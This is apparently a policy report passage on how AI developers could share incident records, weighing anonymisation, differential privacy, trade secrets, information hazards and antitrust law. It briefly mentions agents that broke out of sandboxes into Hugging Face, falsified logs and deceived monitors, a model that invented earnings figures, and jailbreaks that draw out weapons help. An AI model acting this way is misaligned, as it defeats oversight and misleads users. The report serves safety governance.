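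Agents have recognizable styles too. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) studied 33,580 sets of proposed software changes and identified which of five coding agents had written each one, with an F1 score of 97.2%. (F1 counts both missed and mistaken identifications, and 100% is perfect.) Some agents sign their work, so Ghaleb's follow-up study, *AgenTag* (2026), removed names, signatures, links and standard templates. The score for the agents' written descriptions fell only from 97.3% to 94.7%. GitHub Copilot, for example, started 97% of its submissions with a step called "Initial plan".

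These averages slightly overstate how well the method works, because nearly two thirds of the submissions came from one easily recognized agent. The method scored 44.6% on Claude Code's submissions, which numbered only 458, once the agent's signature was removed. But a rival would have far more evidence than a single submission provides, because an incident transcript can run to hundreds of steps.

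Delaying the release of incident data does little to stop style from revealing its source. When Ghaleb trained the classifier on the earlier submissions and tested it on the later ones, over a period of about seven months, the score dropped by only 1.4 points. Giving the quarter instead of the exact date would hide more than a delay, and the data would be little less useful unless other developers needed the date to search their own logs.

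Abstraction (replacing details with a more general description) works better. Sun and colleagues' classifier was still right 91.4% of the time after another model paraphrased the answers, but only 58.1% of the time after that model summarized each answer in a paragraph. At that accuracy, a rival would still guess correctly more often than not.

Financial researchers often use this kind of disguise to hide company names in transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts. In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a language model could still name the company in 66.88% of the transcripts after names, dates and numbers were replaced with placeholders. A more thorough method masked the text, checked whether a model could identify the company, rewrote the text if so, and repeated this up to three times. That cut the figure to 9.04%.

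Both masked versions were less useful than the original. Wu and colleagues had a model read each call and estimate the risk that the company's credit rating would be cut. When the model read the original text, a one-standard-deviation increase in its estimate was associated with a 6.1-point higher chance of a cut. That figure fell to 4.7 points after simple masking and 4.9 after thorough masking, partly because the same words can mean different things at different companies. Laying off 10,000 people may be a sign of trouble at a struggling retailer and of good management at a profitable technology company.

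Since thorough masking lost no more than simple masking, a consortium that masks its reports might as well mask them thoroughly. But it shouldn't expect to match the study's 9%, because the model there had to name a company without a list of candidates, whereas a rival developer would be choosing from five.

A newer study suggests that masking will get harder. In *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026) masked the names of companies and people in 327 earnings calls. A 27-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, still gave the exact stock symbol for 66% of them. The model may have seen some of these public calls in training, which wouldn't be true of a confidential incident. But AI developers are among the most written-about companies in the world, so a model might still recognize one from the details of an incident.

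Members should therefore assume that the others will work out which company sent each warning. A neutral editor could still write every warning in the same style and leave out the company's name, which would make it harder to prove the source to a journalist or a court. For anything longer than a short warning, it would be more realistic to let members know the source and restrict what they may do with the information.

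### Why small-count rules fail

Statistics can give away one company's incident record, even though they don't reveal writing style as transcripts can. Health data custodians usually just hide counts based on only a few patients. If an AI consortium copied that rule by counting incidents rather than companies, it would publish a figure of 40 incidents even if all 40 came from one company.

Agencies that publish business statistics normally require at least three contributors to a published total, according to sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter in a handbook for statistical agencies. With only two, each company could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's.

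The six invented developers in the federated analysis example had 14 break-outs in total, and that figure would pass. It would also pass a stricter test that sdcTools recommends, based on how closely the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest contributor's figure. Developer A knows it had four break-outs, so D can't have had more than ten. D had seven, so A's upper limit is 43% too high.

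The trouble starts when the consortium breaks the total down by cause, which is what developers would find useful. Suppose each company has a one-in-four chance of having had any particular kind of failure that year:

| Companies that had this kind of failure | Share of failure types | What the consortium could publish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | Nothing to report |
| One or two | 65% | Nothing, under a minimum of three |
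| Three or more | 17% | The count |

So the rule would hide nearly four out of five of the failures that had happened, including the new and unusual ones that other developers most need to hear about. National statistics have a similar problem even with millions of contributors. The US government withholds about 60% of the roughly 3.6 million figures in its main tables on employment and wages, according to *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025).

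Companies' own announcements can also undo the protection. If A, B and D publish their counts of four, two and seven, anyone can subtract these from the consortium's total and find that the other three developers had one break-out between them. Each member that publishes its count makes it harder for the consortium to protect the rest. The consortium could probably publish one total a year, but very little about causes.

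### Noise large enough to hide a company

Differential privacy avoids hiding whole categories, but it needs far more noise to hide a company than to hide one incident. The noise scale is still the most that one contribution can change the answer, divided by *ε*. For a company, that change is the largest number of incidents it might report.

Suppose that number is 40 and *ε* is 0.5:

scale = 40 ÷ 0.5 = 80

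standard deviation = √2 × 80 ≈ 113

The true total in the example is 14, but with this much noise, the published figure would fall between −226 and 254 about 95% of the time. If six companies each reported the maximum of 40, the total would be only 240, so a reader could hardly tell the best possible year from the worst.

The consortium could set a lower limit and ignore any incidents above it. These are the results for the same six developers, whose counts were 4, 2, 0, 7, 1 and 0:

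| Most incidents counted per company | Total before noise | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 14 | 113 |
| 7 | 14 | 19.8 |
| 2 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.8 |

A limit of 7 keeps every incident, but the noise is still larger than the total. Choosing 7 after looking at the data would also reveal that the worst company had seven incidents. With a limit of 1, the noise is smaller, but the total only counts companies that had at least one incident. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (2023) describes the same trade-off between noise and distortion in business statistics, where a single hospital or large store can account for most of the jobs in a rural area.

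More members would make the noise smaller relative to the total, but with a limit of 40 and the same average number of incidents per company, the consortium would need about 485 developers to bring it down to a tenth. Raising *ε* to 20 would reduce the standard deviation to 2.8, but the formal guarantee would then mean almost nothing, as in the French cancer study.

*Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024) offers a compromise that gives the largest contributors weaker protection, partly because large firms often have to publish such figures anyway. An AI company with many incidents would be unlikely to agree to weaker protection, since it has the most to hide.

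Webb and colleagues suggest hiding a business's exact figures instead of its presence. Everyone knows that Disneyland exists, and noise large enough to hide it would make the region's employment statistics meaningless. Everyone would also know which companies belonged to an AI consortium. But even if the consortium hid only differences of up to three incidents per company, the noise at *ε* = 0.5 would have a standard deviation of 8.5, more than half the true total.

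Noise is more useful for protecting the people whose conversations appear in a company's records than for protecting the company itself. *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) recommends a similar approach when a few organizations train a model together, because protecting each organization as a whole may be too strict in practice. The consortium would need another way to protect the companies, such as publishing less often or letting only a neutral body see the detailed counts.

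### Trade secrets in a transcript

A developer could accept that rivals know about its incident and still not want them to read the transcript. Much of what makes an agent good at its job is in the scaffolding, meaning the instructions, tools and memory that the developer builds around the model. A full transcript shows most of it at work:

| Part of the record | What a rival could learn | What the developer could share instead |
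|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | How the company directs its agents | The rule that the agent broke |
| Tool calls | Which tools the agent has and how it divides up a long task | The few steps that led to the break-in |
| Chain of thought | How the model plans and corrects itself | A neutral reader's account of why it acted |
| Scoring of the task | What the company rewards in training | Whether the agent was trying to fool the scorer |
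| Model version and date | That a new model exists and how capable it is | Whether the model is in public use |

The last row matters even for a very short report. OpenAI's rivals learned from the Hugging Face break-in that an unreleased research model could find and exploit an unknown software flaw. Thurnherr (2025) warns in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that leaked test results can steer competitors toward research they would not otherwise have thought promising.

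A thorough investigation reveals more of a company's secrets than the transcript does. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular runs of reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results, taught the model to misbehave. The answer could be very useful to other developers, who may be rewarding the same behavior by mistake, but it would also show them how a rival trains its models.

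The best control is **on-site reading**, in which a neutral investigator studies the full record at the company and takes away only conclusions. Developers have already accepted this kind of access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

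METR's reports also state whether the company removed anything important. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. Every consortium report should include such a statement, because it takes little effort to write and lets outsiders rely on a report they can't fully check.

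On-site reading is slow, however, and METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Other developers also have to trust the reader's judgment about what was relevant. An engineer at Google might notice something in OpenAI's transcript that METR's staff had missed, but OpenAI would especially want to keep a competitor's engineers from reading it.

Waiting to share a transcript protects some secrets better than others. Once a model is on sale, its existence is public and anyone can test what it can do. But the company may keep using the same scaffolding and training methods for years, so it would still have to remove details about them from an old transcript.

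### Information that is dangerous in anyone's hands

A jailbreak is still dangerous after the company's name and trade secrets are removed. If a working method for getting weapons advice out of a model leaks, the public is at risk no matter who discovered it. Security researchers call this an information hazard, true information that can do harm by spreading. A patient's record, by contrast, mostly endangers the patient, and only if someone can tell whose it is.

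The most harmful records would be the model's answers. A transcript might contain a jailbreak followed by several pages of accurate instructions for making a dangerous substance. A developer can fix the jailbreak, but the instructions will work just as well in ten years, so delaying the transcript's release helps only with the jailbreak. Even after a fix, the jailbreak may still work on copies of a model whose weights people have already downloaded, because the developer can't update them.

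Other developers need to know which safeguard failed, what kind of request got past it and how serious the answer was. They rarely need the dangerous answer itself. An expert could record that the model "gave accurate help with a step that usually requires specialist training" and leave out the step. The developer reporting the incident should then keep the original on its own secure systems, or destroy it when investigators and the law no longer require it. Members would have to accept the expert's rating without seeing the evidence, and experts can disagree about how much an answer would help a criminal.

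Investigators already edit transcripts this way. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes a message from the Hugging Face break-in in which an agent decides not to join because it considers the attack malicious. The quotation omits an account name and appears to replace the technical method with a general phrase. Readers can still follow the agent's reasons, which are the useful part for anyone studying why some agents refused.

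Thurnherr proposes three tiers for information exchanged between government AI safety institutes. Incident definitions and testing standards are safe to share by default. Detailed testing methods need a case-by-case decision, partly because a method for bringing out a model's dangerous abilities can help someone misuse them. Detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies belong in the most restricted tier because they could expose weaknesses that help someone steal a model, although less detailed versions might be shareable. Most of what an AI consortium would want falls into the two more restricted tiers.

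Jailbreaks are hard to share in abstract form, because developers need the exact wording to test them on their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* acknowledges that some of the material the Forum hopes to share is too sensitive to publish. Its members exchange jailbreak collections directly, so the security of each collection depends on the least careful company that has a copy.

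The risk of a leak rises almost in proportion to the number of people with access. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 people at each of six companies can open the collection, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, by accident or on purpose. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^120, or about 11% a year. With two people per company, it is about 1.2%.

A consortium could reduce that number by having a neutral tester hold the collection, try each jailbreak on every member's model, and tell each company only about its own model's failures. A company whose model resisted a jailbreak would never see its wording. This seems better than keeping six copies, but it would lose some research value, because engineers often learn from attacks that fail. The tester would also become a very attractive target for thieves.

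### Rivals learning from each other's failures

The last kind of leak comes from people who are authorized to see the data. The Forum's agreement limits members to a list of safety purposes, but what they learn about safety often helps them make a better product too. Thurnherr points out that making AI systems safer also makes them more reliable, which blurs the line between safety research and product research.

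One of the cases that OpenAI disclosed in September shows how hard it can be to separate safety information from commercially useful information. A model that couldn't find a company's real earnings made some up. Another developer could use the transcript to train its own model to admit when data are missing. That would make the model safer, but also more attractive to banks that might otherwise have bought OpenAI's.

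A consortium probably can't prevent this kind of benefit and shouldn't try very hard, because the public gains when every company's models stop inventing figures. The arrangement is unfair to the developer that supplied the example, but requiring every member to contribute would fix most of that. Use limits should focus on members that take more than the safety lesson, such as by training a general-purpose model on thousands of transcripts from a rival's model to copy how that model works.

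An auditor may be able to detect copying on that scale. Sun and colleagues trained two copies of the same small model, each on answers from a different source model. A classifier could then tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time, because each had learned patterns from its source's answers. An auditor could look for similar traces in a member's new model. The evidence would be much fainter if the rival's transcripts made up a tiny part of the training data. Some resemblance might also come from text that both companies had collected from the internet, so a match would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove copying.

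A full audit would compare the consortium's access logs with the member's training records. Companies guard those records closely, so the auditor would have to work on site and report only whether the member had broken the rules. Some companies would refuse to expose their most valuable information to protect information that is somewhat less valuable. A more limited audit would check only where the shared files went inside the company, which would catch carelessness but not deliberately hidden copying.

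Members could also use failure data against each other directly, without much technical skill. A list of jailbreaks that work on a competitor's model could help a company get past that model's safeguards and collect answers for its own training. The company's sales staff could quote the competitor's failure rate to a customer, or someone could pass an embarrassing transcript to a reporter.

The neutral tester would remove most of the opportunity, because no member would learn which jailbreaks had worked on another's model. When members need to share the details, the affected developer could have perhaps 30 days to fix the problem before the others see them. Any other developer with the same weakness would stay exposed during that time, so the tester should be able to shorten the wait when it finds the weakness in more than one model or sees signs that attackers already know about it.

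## What competition law allows

Limits on how members use shared records keep one company from exploiting another's failures. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) addresses a different risk, that rivals will cooperate so closely that they stop competing. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all suggested that competition law hinders their joint work on security.

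The debate often confuses exchanging safety data with agreeing to hold back products. Suppose a developer tells five rivals that its agents escaped through a flaw in a software package store. If each rival then checks its own tests, the companies have only exchanged safety data, which is all an incident consortium needs. If all six agree not to release a new model until everyone has fixed the flaw, they have limited what customers can buy. US courts usually weigh the benefits of an exchange against its harms, but they may condemn an agreement to hold back products without considering the reasons for it.

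### How US courts judge an exchange

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". As Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, courts mainly apply one of two standards to agreements between competitors. Fixing prices, dividing up markets and restricting output are normally illegal per se, which means the court won't hear a justification. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs a practice's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. A case under the rule of reason usually has three steps:

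1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or making products worse.
2. The companies show that it also benefits competition.
3. The plaintiff shows that the companies could get the same benefit in a less harmful way.

The Supreme Court has ruled on information exchange for a century. In *American Column & Lumber* (1921), it ruled against hardwood producers who sent each other detailed reports of their prices, sales and stocks and urged one another to limit production. In *Maple Flooring* (1925), it let flooring makers share average costs and figures on past sales. In *Container Corporation* (1969), it ruled against cardboard box makers who supplied about 90% of the southeastern US market and told each other the latest prices they had quoted to particular customers.

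In *United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court confirmed that even exchanging price data isn't automatically illegal, and that the structure of the industry and the nature of the information matter most. A federal appeals court applied that test in *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about oil companies that shared salary data. The court considered how recent and specific the data were, and whether the public could see them too.

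The structure of the industry counts against AI developers, because six large companies can coordinate more easily than sixty. The nature of the information mostly counts in their favor. A company that knows a rival's prices can raise its own more safely, but a company that knows a rival's agents falsified their logs can do little with the fact except check its own agents. Some parts of an incident record are more sensitive:

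| Information | How it could reduce competition | Safer alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Planned release date of the model involved | Rivals could time their own releases around it | Whether the model is already in public use |
| Agent-hours of testing | Rivals could estimate spending and computing power | A combined total |
| Cost of a safeguard | Rivals could match each other's spending | Whether the safeguard worked |
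| Customers suspected of misuse | Rivals could jointly refuse to serve them | Technical signs of misuse, with each company deciding alone what to do |

Sharing safety figures can also weaken competition over safety. If a developer learns that none of its rivals has paid for an expensive monitor, it may decide it doesn't need one either. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, accusing them of using a joint pollution-control program to delay the controls, and the companies settled. A consortium would reduce this risk by sharing what went wrong and which fixes worked, without ranking members by safety spending.

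Sending data through an honest broker doesn't make an exchange legal if the results still help rivals coordinate. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a company that collected figures from competing meat processors and sent them detailed reports on prices, costs and output.

Membership rules can also break the law. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news cooperative whose members could make it hard for their local competitors to join. The Frontier Model Forum has no startup members, and Just Security notes that SpaceXAI, another large developer, doesn't belong. A consortium that holds valuable safety data should publish its entry conditions and apply them equally. It could still require members to contribute their own records, as long as a small developer could realistically do so.

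### The former health care safety zone

Hospitals used to have a simple test for sharing sensitive data on prices, costs and wages. In policy statements from the 1990s, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, created a "safety zone" for surveys of these figures. They would not challenge a survey that met their conditions, except in extraordinary circumstances.

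The table applies those conditions to the six invented developers from the federated analysis example, who had 14 break-outs in 2.5 million agent-hours:

| Condition | Would the developers meet it? |
|---|---|
| A third party manages the survey | Yes, if a charity or another neutral body does |
| The data are more than three months old | Yes for a delayed yearly report, no for an urgent warning |
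| At least five organizations contribute to each figure | Yes, unless two or more decline to answer |
| No contributor accounts for more than 25% of a figure, by weight | No. A has 36% of the agent-hours and D has half the break-outs |
| Nobody can work out an individual contributor's figure | Doubtful with only six members |

Leaving out A, the biggest company, would make the fourth problem worse, because B would then account for 37.5% of the remaining agent-hours. The developers could meet the 25% limit by counting companies instead of incidents. In a statement such as "four of the six had at least one break-out", each company counts for a sixth, or about 17%.

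The three-month wait is too long for a warning system. OpenAI's first known near miss came nine weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, so a warning delayed by three months would have gone out after the attack.

But an exchange could fail these conditions and still be legal, and the agencies wrote them for exchanges of price and wage data. The same policy statements had a separate safety zone for medical information, such as treatment outcomes, that doctors and hospitals jointly gave to the insurers and employers who paid them. That zone had no minimum age for the data and no 25% limit. Incident records resemble treatment outcomes more than prices, although the recipients in an AI consortium would be competitors, not customers.

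The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, calling them too permissive about information sharing, and the FTC followed in July. A senior Justice Department official said that modern software can extract useful signals about competitors from old or combined data, and that an exchange through a third party can do as much harm as a direct one. The department has since demanded older data in at least one case. Under a settlement it proposed in November 2025, RealPage, whose software recommends rents, could train its models on landlords' private data only if the data were at least 12 months old.

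The agencies also issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000. These included a safety zone for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, a limit the largest AI developers would almost certainly exceed. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), they said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

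The agencies then opened a joint inquiry into new guidance. Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that several responses asked the agencies to protect joint safety work by AI developers. The agencies had issued nothing on AI security by August, when Just Security published its analysis. A consortium's lawyers therefore have old cases to work from but no current checklist from the agencies.

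### What cybersecurity companies got

Companies once worried that telling competitors about cyberattacks could violate antitrust law. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said jointly that antitrust law was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that such information is usually technical and very different from information like current prices or business plans. The same reasoning applies to information about most jailbreaks and sandbox escapes.

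A policy statement describes what federal enforcers intend to do, but it doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can win three times their losses. Congress therefore went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which private organizations don't violate antitrust law by exchanging certain information about cyber threats and defenses for cybersecurity purposes. According to Just Security, the Act may not have changed much about what was legal, but it gave companies much more certainty.

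The Act would cover part of an AI incident record. A flaw in a package store is a software vulnerability, whoever finds it, so one developer could tell another how an attacker might use it. The Act fits less well with information about why an agent looked for the flaw or how the agent deceived the people monitoring it.

The 2015 Act expired on September 30, 2025. A temporary funding law revived it that November, and another law in early 2026 extended it to September 30, 2026. A company relying on it now has to check whether Congress has extended it again. An AI exemption should last longer than a few months at a time, because developers will not build a permanent exchange that depends on a law that may lapse in the next budget dispute.

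Companies can also use two older procedures. The Justice Department issues business review letters, which tell companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they describe, and the FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Both can take months, but during the COVID pandemic the agencies promised answers within seven days of receiving the information they needed. In July 2020 the Justice Department cleared a plan by Eli Lilly, AstraZeneca and four other companies to exchange information about manufacturing capacity for antibody treatments, as long as they didn't discuss prices.

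The second procedure comes from the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Companies that notify the government of a joint research venture are liable only for actual damages, instead of triple damages, if they lose an antitrust suit, and courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead notes that the law's definition of a joint venture includes collecting and exchanging research information but excludes agreements to restrict output.

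Just Security regards both procedures as poorly suited to AI because researchers need to contact each other quickly and often informally. This objection is fair when two engineers want to compare notes on a new attack, but weaker for a consortium, which would have a written contract, a fixed membership and a standard way to send warnings. The members could submit those rules for review once, before the first emergency, instead of requesting a new letter for each incident.

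### Agreements to delay a release

An agreement to delay a model is much riskier because it restricts output. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which developers would pause work on a type of model after a test showed that it had dangerous abilities. They described four versions, and Felstead assessed the antitrust risk of each in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*:

| Version | Antitrust risk |
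|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause when any member's model fails a test | High, because a court could find it illegal per se |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells them when to pause | Somewhat lower, but one company's failure still stops another's product |
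| A law requires developers to pause | None |

For a pause to work, companies need to commit in advance, verify that the others have stopped and penalize any that haven't, but a plaintiff could use each of those terms as evidence of an illegal agreement.

Safety is a weak defense for a restraint on competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because engineers who competed on price might do dangerously poor work. The Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Companies can argue that an agreement makes competition work better, but not that competition itself is too dangerous. In 1986 the Court rejected a similar defense from Indiana dentists who had agreed to withhold X-rays from insurers and claimed that this protected patients.

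A court might apply competition law more flexibly to AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. Felstead considers that possible in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* but points out that a company's chief lawyer has to consider the years of lawsuits before any court agrees.

The *Professional Engineers* decision is much less of a problem for an exchange of incident data. A developer that learns about a flaw from a rival can sell a safer model, and better products are the kind of benefit that courts count. The companies would be arguing that the exchange improves their products, and none of them would have agreed to compete less.

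An exchange of information can still turn into an agreement by accident. Suppose one member says on a call that it is halting its cybersecurity tests until it finds a fix, and the other five say they will do the same. A court could infer that they had agreed to halt testing. In its warnings, the consortium should explain what failed and how to check for it, and let each company decide on its own whether to stop a test or postpone a model.

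### Distillation

The best evidence that antitrust law has stopped AI developers from cooperating concerns distillation, which is only partly a safety issue. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Companies often do this with their own models, but early in 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each described large-scale attempts by outsiders, including Chinese developers, to copy American models this way.

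The copy acquires many of the original's abilities but not necessarily its safeguards. If its creators publish the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards that remain. Just Security quotes Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, as telling Congress that distillation had helped reduce the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

No single company can see a whole distillation campaign, because the people behind it can spread their queries across several providers. To find these people, companies could compare account details, network addresses, patterns of use and hashed prompts (prompts converted into codes that match only if the originals were identical). Just Security also reports Meserole's testimony that antitrust concerns had made the Forum's members cautious about even discussing detection, and that they had not discussed countermeasures at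 all.

AI companies that compare technical signs of distillation are exchanging information, but agreeing to cut off the same customers could be a group boycott, which is a serious antitrust violation. Distillation also threatens the companies' profits because it helps others offer similar models cheaply. A court might reasonably ask whether rivals that jointly blocked a customer were protecting the public or their market.

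In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. He didn't recommend particular legislation because the Forum has a policy against lobbying. He also described the Forum's channel for sharing vulnerabilities and threats as a success, so legal fear evidently hasn't stopped all sharing. That fear seems strongest where customers and commercial interests are involved, and most incident records don't need to include either.

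### The 2026 bill

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, two Democratic and two Republican U.S. senators introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would create an antitrust exemption for AI security. The bill covers both data exchange and agreements to delay, but treats them differently.

**Covered risks.** The bill lists six dangers:

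- A hostile state (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran) steals, distills or weaponizes AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health.
- AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, contain or shut it down, including through deceptive or unauthorized activity.
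- AI improves itself, or helps other AI improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the dangers above.
- AI is vulnerable to unauthorized access that could lead to one of these dangers or benefit a hostile state.

The definition refers to the "potential" for AI to do these things and includes development and testing. It should therefore cover near misses and failed tests, which California's reporting rules mostly leave out.

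Companies must exchange information in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with a covered risk. No more than an "insubstantial" part of the exchange may serve another purpose. This will be hard to judge, since a safer model is often also a better product. Companies may benefit commercially without having that as their purpose, but a plaintiff would search their emails for evidence that someone wanted the data for commercial reasons.

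The bill's exemption is an affirmative defense, so if someone sues, the companies must show that they more likely than not met its conditions. They may still have to go through an expensive lawsuit, so the bill protects them less than the word "exemption" suggests. Good records of why they shared each item would help their defense.

A company that receives information must use it for a covered security purpose and have reasonable controls to limit other uses. A consortium could write these controls into its data use agreement, for example by limiting access to named safety staff and requiring a log of every file they open.

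**Notice to the Justice Department.** Companies can exchange information without telling anyone. Before they jointly delay or limit a model, they must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. The notice is not made public, and the companies don't need approval. The bill sets no maximum length for the delay.

The part of the bill on exchanging information doesn't permit price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolizing, boycotts or sharing information about prices and costs. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop a collaboration if the companies can't prove their defense, or if their actions would probably increase the risks overall.

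The limits in the 2026 bill are nearly identical to those in the 2015 cybersecurity law, but the bill omits that law's bans on exchanging customer lists and "information regarding future competitive planning". Companies would struggle to track distillation without discussing customer accounts, or to coordinate a delay without discussing release plans. A consortium that shares only incident data doesn't need to discuss either, so it could adopt the stricter 2015 list in its own rules.

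The ban on boycotts also means that a joint decision to block suspected distillers might not count as an exchange of information. It might fall under the separate provision on jointly limiting the use of AI, in which case the companies would have to notify the Justice Department first.

### Which incidents the bill would leave out

The sponsors had national security in mind, so the bill would protect some incident records and not others:

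| Record | Likely to be covered? |
|---|---|
| Agents escape from a sandbox and falsify their logs | Yes, because people lose the ability to contain and monitor them |
| A jailbreak gets a model to help with a biological weapon | Yes |
| Agents attack real companies because a vendor left a test connected to the internet | Unclear, because human error opened the way out |
| A model invents a company's earnings | No |
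| A jailbreak produces harassment or fraudulent emails | No, in most cases |
| A chatbot gives a patient dangerous medical advice | No |
| The number of test runs that ended safely | Probably, if companies need it to evaluate a covered risk |

The third row describes the fault at Irregular that affected four developers in 2026. A lawyer could argue that agents breaking into real systems without permission had reduced their developers' control. But companies shouldn't have to settle that question before warning each other about a network setting. Congress could fix this by also covering failures in the environments where developers test AI.

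The bill would not make it illegal to share records it doesn't cover. Companies would still have to defend those exchanges under the rule of reason. However, cautious lawyers might assume that only the listed risks are safe to discuss, and block exchanges about ordinary failures that nobody would have challenged. The bill should state that it doesn't change the law on other kinds of sharing. The bill also gives no protection from private lawsuits over harm an AI system causes.

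### Europe

A US exemption wouldn't protect the developers in the European Union, where they all do business. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements and coordinated behavior that restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide sales. The EU's top court has held that competitors can break the law by coordinating after a single meeting. In a 2024 case about Portuguese banks, it confirmed that exchanging information can be illegal by its nature, even if the companies have agreed on nothing else.

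An agreement that restricts competition can still be legal if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. Sharing a warning about an agent's escape route should easily meet all four conditions. Sharing every transcript might restrict competition more than necessary if a summary would have been enough.

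Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, discussing general technical matters, including health and safety, is usually harmless if the information isn't confidential. Most incident records are confidential, so a consortium would still have to remove release plans and similar details from them. It could also ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter, the nearest European equivalent of a business review.

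The European Commission has punished companies whose technical cooperation reduced competition over quality. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for using technical meetings to agree with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the group. AI developers would also risk being fined if they used a consortium to agree on how much safety was enough.

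### Whether developers need an exemption

Supporters of the bill say that company lawyers are blocking useful cooperation. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say the same in private. It also cites a 2024 analysis in which the Institute for Law & AI predicted that cautious legal teams would prevent significant contact between ordinary staff at different companies. Researchers may not bother to ask if they have to wait for a legal review. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released, and Felstead suggests that antitrust concerns may have been the reason.

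Much of this evidence comes from interested parties. Just Security's analysis discloses that its writers developed an earlier version of the proposal and advised the bill's sponsors. Google endorsed the bill, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). Companies also have other reasons to keep their failures private, such as embarrassment, and antitrust law gives them a more respectable one to cite. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who supports the bill, argues for passing it because it would remove that excuse.

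Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an exemption. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes them anonymously, so readers can't tell who has worked for AI companies. Many thought current law could handle genuine cooperation but would welcome guidance or quick business review letters. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In *Allied Tube* (1988), for example, the Supreme Court ruled against a maker of steel electrical conduit after steel producers had packed a safety association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its code.

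Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking permission to limit development together (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In August he had described competition among model developers as healthy (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026), and an agreement to slow down would put that competition at risk. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses the request as "a ruse".

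The critics worry mostly about a coordinated slowdown, and their objections to one are strong, because a few leading companies could agree to spend less on new models and call it caution. If society needs a pause, a law requiring one would be safer than a private agreement and would remove the antitrust problem. The same objections hardly apply to a warning about a package store, because such a warning would not raise prices or delay any product.

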